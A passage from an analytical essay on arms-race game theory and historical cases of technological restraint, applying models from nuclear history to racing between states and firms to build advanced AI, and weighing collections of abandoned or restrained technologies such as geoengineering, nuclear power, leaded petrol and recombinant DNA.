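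Cost and changing military needs affected the size of stockpiles even without agreements. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, five years before the first treaty limits on American and Soviet missiles, then shrank as the armed forces retired older weapons. The Soviet stockpile kept growing for almost twenty more years, although the Soviet economy was smaller, so cost did not stop a government determined to pay.

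The test ban is the strongest evidence that public protest helped. People had campaigned against radioactive fallout, and the treaty banned the tests that spread most of it. Those tests were also the easiest to detect, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign mattered. Large crowds in western Europe protested against new American missiles in the early 1980s, but the missiles began to arrive in 1983 anyway. The INF Treaty removed them a few years later, after Gorbachev had come to power. The protests may have made leaders keener to negotiate.

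Near-disasters also seem to have helped. Talks on a test ban had dragged on since 1958, but the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreement within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. They also set up a direct communications link. Although the crisis made both countries more careful, they went on enlarging their arsenals.

### Limiting a weapon and preventing one

Most of these agreements dealt with weapons that already existed, which made the bargaining easier in some ways. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and knew what it was giving up and what the other could do to it. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Before a weapon is built, each rival may still hope to be the only one to get it.

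The NPT provides some evidence about prevention, because most of its members have never had a nuclear weapon. It shows that many countries can decline a weapon that others already have, often with a powerful ally to protect them. The ABM Treaty is a smaller example. It banned developing and testing space-based anti-missile systems, which neither side had, and neither deployed one while the treaty lasted. The technical difficulty and cost of such systems might have prevented deployment anyway.

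Countries can also undo the effects of a failed limit on numbers, which they can't do after a failed ban on invention. If Russia and the United States each add 500 warheads now that New START has expired, a later treaty could remove them. Gromyko's plan would have destroyed every American bomb within three months, but the people who had built them would still have known how to build more.

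## What mathematical models of races show

Whether rivals can reach a bargain depends on how much each expects to gain by building a weapon and how much it expects to lose if only the other builds one. Mathematical models quantify these expectations to show when racing is rational, and therefore what people must believe if they make the rival claim.

### Richardson's equations

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson spent the last 25 years of his life on a mathematical theory of the causes of war, according to Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016). In his model of an arms race, as Olinick (2024) describes it, a rival's spending pushes a country's own spending up, the burden of what it already spends holds it down, and outside sources of good or ill will push it either way. If x and y are the two countries' arms, then:

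change in x per year = ky − ax + g

change in y per year = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how strongly cost and fatigue restrain each country, and g and h measure each country's standing grievance. The race settles at a fixed level if restraint outweighs reaction (ab > kl), and grows without limit if reaction outweighs restraint (kl > ab).

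Suppose two identical countries start with no arms, and grievance adds 10 units a year to each. If the reaction is 0.2 and the restraint 0.4, each country has 10 units after one year, 18 after two and 24.4 after three. Its arms level off at 50 units, where the yearly increase from reaction and grievance (0.2 × 50 + 10) equals the reduction from restraint (0.4 × 50). If the reaction is instead 0.4 and the restraint 0.2, the first three years look similar, at 10, 22 and 36.4 units, but each country has about 260 units after ten years and 1,870 after twenty.

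An unstable race can also end in disarmament. If goodwill replaces grievance, so that g and h are −10, countries that start with fewer than 50 units each will disarm completely. If they start with more than 50 each, they will still build without limit.

Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think, so even the runaway case does not support the inevitability claim. Real countries also change how they react. The American nuclear stockpile shrank after 1967 while the Soviet one grew for almost twenty more years, which is hard to explain if each country's reaction to its rival's arms is constant. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) makes the model more realistic by adding the delay between ordering weapons and receiving them, and a term for psychological and information conflict.

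### Build or hold

In game theory, each player chooses its best option given what it expects the other to do. Suppose two states can each build a dangerous technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10, unless the technology causes a disaster, which has chance p. If both build, each gets 0 unless there is a disaster, which has chance q. In a disaster, each state loses 100, whoever caused it.

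On average, a state that builds alone gets 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. A state that holds while its rival builds gets −10(1 − p) − 100p, or −10 − 90p. If both build, each gets −100q.

| Chance of disaster | Both hold | Build while rival holds | Hold while rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, q = 10% | 0 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −10 |
| p = 15%, q = 20% | 0 | −6.5 | −23.5 | −20 |
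| p = 15%, q = 30% | 0 | −6.5 | −23.5 | −30 |

When p is 5 per cent and q is 10 per cent, building is better whatever the rival does. A state that builds gets 4.5 instead of 0 if its rival holds, and −10 instead of −14.5 if its rival builds. Both states therefore build and get −10, although each would have got 0 if both had held. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it is what people usually have in mind when they make the rival claim.

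When p is 15 and q is 20, each state does best by copying its rival. Holding is better against a state that holds (a payoff of 0 instead of −6.5), and building is better against a state that builds (−20 instead of −23.5). Two outcomes are stable, both states holding or both building, because either state would do worse by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

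If q rises to 30 per cent, holding becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. If its rival builds, a state would get −30 by building too, compared with −23.5 by holding.

More generally, if its rival holds, a state does better by building only if p is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If its rival builds, the state does better by building too only if q is below 10 per cent plus nine tenths of p. If p is 5 per cent and q is 20 per cent, each state wants to build only if the other holds, so each has a reason to commit to building first.

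In the stag hunt, a state's best choice also depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to build. If it puts that chance at r, holding is worth −23.5r on average and building is worth −6.5(1 − r) − 20r, so holding is better as long as r is below 65 per cent. Two states that both prefer to hold can therefore end up building because of a false belief about a rival, like the American belief in a missile gap. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes a related danger, that a competitor who overestimates its rival's capability may put too much into its own and raise the risk of disaster.

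Agreements can change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state gains 4.5 by breaking a mutual hold. If an agreement gave each state a benefit worth 5 for as long as both kept to it, neither would have a reason to break it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain of this kind, in which a state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Deterrence proposals for AI would instead lower the payoff from building alone.

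*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The race changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt when the chance of disaster exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from disaster, which gives 10/110 in the game above. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and that the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do. Under these assumptions, holding back while a rival builds is never the better choice unless disaster is certain.

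The essay is also right that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, but fear of losing makes trust much harder. Suppose losing the race is as bad as a disaster, so a state that holds while its rival builds always gets −100. With p at 15 per cent and q at 20, the game is still a stag hunt, but holding is now the better choice only if the chance that the rival will build is below about 7.5 per cent, down from 65. A government with that fear would need very good verification before it could hold.

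### How many teams race, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to produce the first AI. Unlike the states in the game above, every team builds, and each chooses only how carefully. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

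Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing its own.

The table uses their formulas to show the chance that a race ends in disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2. This value of μ means that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

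| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five teams, each expects to win less often, so it risks less by being careless. Teams' knowledge of where they stand adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and two teams that know they are closely matched will each cut precautions to get ahead.

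There are exceptions. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win. If capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues' finding that shared knowledge can make a race more dangerous complicates the case for inspections, since inspectors would tell rivals how close they are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) revised that finding. In its model, states that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are close and drastically reduce safety, but they may also find that they are far apart and compete less. Public knowledge is therefore usually less dangerous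 than private knowledge. The paper also found that a race is usually more dangerous if a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the extreme case, in which the highest score always wins, which may be why they were more pessimistic about shared knowledge.

### How safety work can raise the risk

In the stag hunt, with p at 15 per cent and q at 20, both states can hold off building, and if they do, there is no chance of disaster. Suppose researchers make the technology safer, so that p falls to 5 per cent and q to 10. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which both states build, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 10 per cent.

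Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, call this effect risk compensation and study it in a longer game in which two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has learned enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that has learned everything can use the technology safely.

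In one example, enmity between two states is fairly low and one starts ahead. If each use of the most powerful version of the technology carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, both states wait at first, and use a weaker version if the one behind catches up. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both use the most powerful version throughout. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

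Once a technology is safe enough, however, further safety improvements always reduce the risk. Improvements are also more likely to help when enmity between the states is high, because the states would have used the dangerous version anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety advances until they have larger ones to share. That advice would be hard to follow, since a researcher would need to know roughly where the thresholds were.

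In these models, a close race can be either more or less dangerous than an uneven one. Hatz's summary mentions only the particular dangers of closely matched competitors. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, it waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. But if enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance of winning, it gambles. In one set of examples, a laggard that uses its best technology runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster, but after catching up it could get the same performance at a risk of 1 per cent. A close race is then safer than one in which a desperate state is slightly behind.

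These results depend on whether the states can wait and learn, and on which equilibrium the researchers examine. Where several equilibria were possible, Stafford and colleagues chose the least dangerous one, so their figures are for rivals who coordinate well.

### Newer models of restraint

Several recent papers model when competitors would slow down voluntarily. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth −C, and losing is worth 0 in the most hostile case.

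Their formulas imply that if the two states are equally capable and fairly sure how the race would go, both race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 there are two stable outcomes, as in the stag hunt, and above 8.9 pausing is best whatever the rival does. More uncertainty makes racing less sure to win and lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races.

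Roussel and colleagues present C as a correction to Armstrong and colleagues' model, because it lets disaster be much worse than winning is good. But making disaster worse has the same effect as lowering enmity in the older model. The all-or-nothing choice is the more important change, because it creates the situation where the outcome depends on trust. A state that pauses in their model can still win, so their "pause" resembles slow and perfectly safe development more than a ban. The work has not yet gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

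Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in response to the September 2026 call by Anthropic's head for a slower pace. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and there is danger only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Suppose also that the disaster rate is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety. If that rate is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or keep pace with safety, and above 1, racing throughout is no longer stable. If safety advances at nine tenths of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety work makes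 restraint easier here because a firm gives up less growth by keeping pace with it. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety work instead made a particular technology less dangerous to use. In both models, a smaller danger can encourage racing.

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide their progress for a time. When the risk is intermediate, a slowdown may last only if that time is short, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals was dangerous, but the teams in their model chose a safety level once and could not react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide on this point for designing an agreement, since an agreement works partly by letting each side respond to cheating.

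Rivalry may also be only part of why developers rush. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for future gains, neglect of the danger to others, and the contest itself. Only the contest requires a competitor, so an impatient developer with no rivals could still go too fast.

### The Trojan horse

All these models show what players should do if they understand their own interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that people may be racing when it is not in their interest. She imagines several cities, each hurrying to drag in a huge wooden horse before its enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city doesn't have a good enough reason to bring one in just because the others are doing so.

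This is the case in the game above when p is 15 per cent and q is 30 per cent. Both states might build, although each would do better to hold. We can't tell just from seeing two states build whether they are in that position or in a prisoner's dilemma. Grace thinks the difference matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others, and because they give up on coordination when they assume that stopping would be against their rivals' interests. In an earlier article for Time, she compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person sprints because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too.

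Her argument shows that racing can be a mistake, but not that racing to build AI is one. That depends on how likely the horse is to hold soldiers, and on whether a city that refuses a horse is safe from the soldiers its neighbours let in. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that investors normally have reason to wait when a mistake would be costly, because the most they can lose is what they put in. Waiting protects a state less well if a rival's mistake would destroy them both. Talk of a race could also help create one. Han and colleagues warn that belief in an AI race, whether or not the race is real, may lead people to cut corners on safety.

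### Where the numbers come from

The payoffs in the worked game are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If winning were worth 100 instead of 10, building against a rival that holds would be the better choice at any p below 50 per cent, rather than only below 9 per cent. A reader of the philosophy teacher's essay suggested that a leader might value winning so highly because advanced AI could save the leader from ageing and death.

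A model that gives each state one set of payoffs also leaves out conflicts within the state. The American air force could gain from a missile build-up even if the country did not, and Truman's scientific advisers disagreed about the hydrogen bomb. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party facing an election may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run. Grace makes a similar argument about companies, that it may not matter to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it matters a great deal to their investors and researchers.

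The hardest problem is that the parties disagree about p and q. Suppose one government believes they are 5 and 10 per cent, while the other believes they are 15 and 20. The more optimistic government will build regardless of what its rival does. The more worried one would hold off if its rival did, but once its rival builds, it does better to build too. Inspectors could tell each government what the other was doing, but they couldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about how a technology nobody has built yet would behave.

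## Collections of cases, including technologies that were stopped

The models show when holding back from a dangerous technology would be advantageous, but not whether anyone has done so. Several researchers have collected cases in which governments, companies and professions held back. Most of their lists contain cases chosen by outcome, so they can't show how often warnings succeed, but comparing them with cases of pursuit gives some idea of why some technologies were restrained and others weren't.

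### Maas's list of abandoned technologies

In his 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas lists about twenty examples of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, grouped by apparent cause. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The abandoned projects include Edward Teller's planned bomb with the force of 10 billion tons of TNT, an early Soviet computer network called OGAS, and an American scheme to keep half a billion copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals. By Maas's count, countries also undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

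He gives no rule for choosing examples, and some don't fit his own definition of restraint. One is the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving. Weavers went without it for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, so nobody decided against it. He also cites a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but many historians now think the shoguns controlled guns rather than banning them, since farmers kept using guns to protect their crops.

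In some of Maas's cases, the people in charge apparently thought the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In others, political instability or infighting ended the project. He finds genuine concern about danger, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure only "in a few cases". Only a small part of his list therefore helps us judge whether warnings work.

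He also writes that it seems to have been easier for one country or institution to hold back when development would take a long time, the reward was uncertain and there was nothing profitable to sell along the way. It also seems to have been easier when a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He concludes that this history offers no "blueprint for a reliable policy path".

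### Three resisted temptations

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would fall mainly on others. The researchers found possible examples by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked a promising one to study. The project's index, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, lists three cases that Jeffrey Heninger researched and more than a dozen that the project did not investigate, including airships, fracking and the genetic engineering of humans.

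Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Until 2006 scientists regarded the subject as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 the number had risen to more than 50. But most climate scientists still opposed geoengineering, public funders rarely paid for research, and environmental groups campaigned against two planned outdoor experiments, neither of which took place. Without such experiments, governments can say they don't know enough about the risks to go ahead. The restraint has weakened since 2023. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund several small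 outdoor experiments.

Countries have treated nuclear power very differently. France produces about 70 per cent of its electricity from it and pushed its programme through without a parliamentary debate, despite large protests. Italy closed its four plants after a referendum in 1987, and in 2011, 94 per cent of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany decided to close its plants. AI Impacts cites a calculation that closing half of them cost Germany $3.4 billion a year in higher running costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The calculation put the benefit from avoided waste and accident risk at $0.2 billion a year.

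The United States never banned nuclear power, but safety rules became so strict that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger could not tell whether opponents of nuclear power intended this. Slower growth in demand for electricity and high interest rates also led American companies to cancel reactors in those years. He estimates that the country forgoes savings of $16 billion a year and up to 20,000 lives, but this assumes that new reactors would replace coal plants. If they replaced gas plants, the direct saving would almost disappear and the number of lives saved would fall to about 2,000.

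The remaining case is a research method, the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test whether a vaccine works. This takes about two months, while a standard trial takes many more. After a series of scandals, Congress passed a law in 1974 that set up review boards to approve medical research. AI Impacts (2023) argues that these boards are cautious because people blame them for harm but give them little credit for discoveries. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part in challenge trials, but researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Heninger describes the method as slowed rather than abandoned, because scientists have used it for dozens of diseases.

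He estimates that challenge trials could have brought the vaccines forward by two months. Spreading the total American cost of the pandemic evenly over 25 months, he estimates that those two months would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 American lives. When he instead compares deaths in the years before and after vaccination began, he gets 20,000 lives. Both figures depend on whether manufacturers could have supplied doses two months sooner, which is uncertain.

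In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws general lessons from the three cases. He thinks social norms can restrain even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them, and that scientists have unusual influence while a field is young. He also argues that preventing people from using a technology slows its development, because builders don't get the practice that would make it cheaper and safer. He warns that some of this is very speculative and that he wrote with more confidence than he felt.

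Heninger's main doubt is whether any single actor stood to gain the full value of these technologies. Geoengineering might save trillions of dollars, but the savings would be spread across the world, and a large country acting alone would gain on the order of $10 billion a year. A government weighing its own interests therefore gave up perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth of the total. The benefits of earlier vaccines would also have been spread widely, although he thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions in extra profit by finishing two months earlier.

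People have restrained both nuclear power and geoengineering, but Heninger argues that coal kills far more people than nuclear power and that the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of unchecked warming. If he is right, society can block a technology that people fear, but that technology may not be the most dangerous one.

### Have we ever said no?

The technology executive Mustafa Suleyman argues in his book *The Coming Wave* that powerful general-purpose technologies always spread. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and Japan shut itself off for almost 300 years, but he says that in the long run "none of it worked". In *Efficacy of AI Activism: Have We Ever Said No?*, Harrison (2023) replies that a delay of centuries, or even of a few years, may be worth having. Harrison also thinks Suleyman chose the wrong comparison, because whether people can restrain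 a technology depends on who is developing it and why. Inventors such as Carl Benz were not working for giant companies during a rivalry between great powers.

Harrison therefore looked for technologies with similar commercial or strategic backing that had been restrained, perhaps partly because of protest. He chose six: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs (the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer) and genetically modified crops. For each, he estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of restraint.

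| Outcome | Harrison's estimate of the effect of protest |
|---|---|
| Tougher British climate targets in 2019 | 40–70 points |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a "nuclear freeze" in the 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
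| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up the nuclear weapons it inherited | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

He concludes that protesters can defeat corporate lobbies and influence policy on strategic technologies, that they help experts pressing for the same thing inside government, and that disasters such as Fukushima make their work easier.

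Harrison says he spent only two to five hours on each case and may have missed important facts. He also discloses that he has taken part in protests against AI. He gets some details wrong, writing that Italy never introduced nuclear power and dating the letter that helped stop SCoPEx to February 2022. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, sent that letter a year earlier.

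The two geoengineering cases show how much the order of events matters. The committee overseeing SCoPEx suspended its test flight about a month after that letter, which makes the letter a likely cause. The SPICE team postponed its experiment in September 2011, but the campaigners' open letter appeared later the same day. When the team cancelled the experiment in 2012, its lead scientist cited a conflict of interest over a patent. Some of the team had expected opposition, so campaigners may have had an influence before they wrote anything, but the evidence for this is weaker than in the SCoPEx case.

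A reader, Jobst Heitzig, found a more basic error in the estimates. Harrison first defined the influence of protest as 100 per cent minus the chance that restraint would have happened without it. That definition treated restraint as certain once people protested, just because restraint did follow. Suppose Germany had a 50 per cent chance of closing its reactors without protests and a 60 per cent chance with them. The protests added 10 points, but the formula gives 50. The formula would still give 50 if the protests had annoyed voters and lowered the chance to 40 per cent. Harrison accepted the point the next day and redefined his figures as the difference between the two chances.

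The new definition is correct, but his cases still aren't enough to estimate the two numbers it requires. To estimate them, he would have to compare places that had protests with similar places that had none, and count the protests that failed. He deliberately left out cases of restraint without significant protest, and he chose no case in which protest failed. France is an obvious example of failed protest, since its government built nuclear reactors despite public opposition in the streets. His estimates are therefore informed guesses.

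### Leaded petrol

Cases in which people ignored a warning are easier to find. In December 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) describes how scientists warned the company in 1922, including one who had worked on the compound and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service also asked about the danger, and Thomas Midgley, who led the research, admitted that nobody had experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

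In October 1924 workers making tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that 5 of the plant's 49 workers died within days and 35 more fell seriously ill. Other counts put the deaths at six or seven. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned leaded petrol, and in 1925 the manufacturers halted production for more than nine months.

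At a Public Health Service conference on 20 May 1925, industry speakers claimed that there was no alternative to lead. Midgley's team had found other additives, but lead was cheap and likely to be very profitable. In January 1926 seven experts reported to the Surgeon General, and the government concluded that diluted lead posed no immediate threat to the public. An earlier federal study, paid for by General Motors, had also cleared the product. Rosner and Markowitz found that by 1924 the contract for that study required the manufacturer's approval before publication.

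Within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. The United States took leaded petrol off the market by 1986 and Europe by 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ordered the United States to give up biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned countries from developing, making or keeping them, but it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. From about 1974 much of the work went on in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. By some estimates, the programme employed up to about 60,000 people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian president, Boris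 Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no programme. The United States may have encouraged the mistake. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued that double agents had fed Moscow false reports of secret American work.

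This belief resembles the American belief in a missile gap, but it can't fully explain the programme. Soviet generals wanted new weapons, and leading biologists lobbied for it because it would bring money to a field that Stalin's government had badly damaged by suppressing genetics. Western governments had little idea of the programme's scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

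### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. Two years later other Californian scientists found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms.

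In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the research it funded. It later relaxed those rules as no harm appeared.

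As far as anyone knows, no scientist broke the moratorium. But it lasted only seven months, covered few experiments, and was proposed by leaders of the small field it applied to. Stanford University applied for a patent on the new method in November 1974, but no company depended on it yet. Scientists found it harder to obey restrictions once they had more to gain from the research. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it, then destroyed the results.

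### Weather as a weapon

From 1967 to 1972 the US Air Force secretly flew more than 2,600 missions over Laos and Vietnam, dropping chemicals into clouds to lengthen the rainy season and turn enemy supply routes to mud. The method was cheap, killed nobody directly and was hard to detect, so military planners had good reason to want it.

Harrison notes that the government stopped its Vietnam-era weather flights in July 1972, two days after a journalist exposed them. The treaty against hostile uses of environmental modification opened for signature in 1977, after senators had pressed for one. Maas says that treaties ended the weather programmes of that era, but this one came five years too late to have done so. It may have helped prevent a revival.

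Publicity is a better explanation, though the United States was also withdrawing from the war, and officials could not show how much extra rain they had produced, so they had little to lose by giving up the weapon. The treaty bans only methods with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. A small operation of the same kind might still be legal under it, and outsiders would struggle to tell the result from ordinary rain.

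### The cases side by side

| Case | When people knew of the danger | Who could stop it | What they gave up | Could outsiders see compliance? | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922, before it went on sale | Manufacturers; health officials | A cheap additive that had substitutes | Yes, by testing petrol | Nine months in production; over three years in New York City |
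| Soviet biological weapons | Long before the 1972 ban | Soviet leaders | Nothing | No | No restraint |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971–73, before most experiments | The scientists themselves, then funders | Seven months of certain experiments | Partly, in a small field that published its results | Seven months, then years of strict rules |
| Weather warfare | By 1972, when the press exposed it | The American government | A weapon of uncertain effect | Poorly | Since 1972, as far as anyone knows |
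| Geoengineering | Before any large experiment | Scientists, funders and advisory committees | Research and possible cooling | Yes, for large releases | Decades, but weakening |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Before the 2011 decision | The national government | Billions of dollars a year | Yes | Since 2011; last plants closed in 2023 |
| Challenge trials for Covid-19 | Before the pandemic | Review boards and regulators | Perhaps two months | Yes | About a year |

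### Which patterns survive

Germany and Italy refute the strict inevitability claim. Both gave up a working technology at a high price, and other countries' continued use of it shows that it was useful. But the same comparison supports a weaker version of Suleyman's argument. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*, China approved an average of ten new reactors a year between 2022 and 2025. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025. Most of the restraint in these collections was limited to certain countries or has lasted less than a lifetime.

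It also seems to matter whether the people who feared the technology controlled the work. The biologists who wrote to their colleagues in 1974 could stop their own experiments, and a review board can refuse a trial, but the scientists who wrote to General Motors in 1922 could only try to persuade the company. This pattern separates the successes from the failures, so it does not come from choosing only successes, but seven cases are too few to establish it. It also makes timing look less important than Korzekwa suggests, because the warnings about lead came before any leaded gasoline was on sale.

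Choosing cases because the technology was stopped probably exaggerates the importance of accidents. The Fukushima accident came just before Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power, and people still cite old medical scandals when they argue against human challenge trials. But European protesters turned their governments against genetically modified crops without any such disaster, and the deaths of workers making the lead additive in 1924 stopped leaded petrol only briefly.

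Counting projects that failed for other reasons makes restraint look more common than it was. Maas's list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which he says were abandoned partly because of cost, the orbiting copper needles, which communications satellites made unnecessary, and missiles driven by nuclear ramjets. The United States cancelled its nuclear ramjet missile in 1964, when ordinary ballistic missiles could already do the job, and Russia has since tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Harrison was stricter and left out an American supersonic airliner and a scheme to dig with nuclear explosions, because technical trouble, cost or a lack of customers explained their end better than protest did.

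Abandoned ideas that left no record have the opposite effect. If an engineer drops a dangerous proposal after talking to a colleague, it won't appear on any list. If Berg's colleagues had persuaded him to drop the whole subject, we might never have heard of it. We can't assume that these omissions cancel out the failed projects, since nobody knows how many there are of either.

A country can also appear to have given up a technology while secretly pursuing it. In 1985 a researcher compiling a list like Maas's could reasonably have included the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons. Any recent entry that depends on a government's word may be wrong in the same way, so the most reliable cases are those that outsiders can check, such as closed power stations.

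Maas's count of nuclear weapons programmes comes closest to avoiding these problems, because it includes countries that went ahead as well as countries that stopped. Nine countries still have nuclear weapons, so if each programme belonged to a different country, between 22 of 31 and 29 of 38 programmes, or roughly three quarters, ended without a lasting arsenal. Not all of these count as technological restraint, since defeat in war and foreign pressure ended some programmes and others never got beyond discussion. Still, the figure covers countries that considered one dangerous technology, whatever they decided, and no such rate can be calculated from the other collections.

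## Experiments and surveys on how analogies and talk of a race affect judgement

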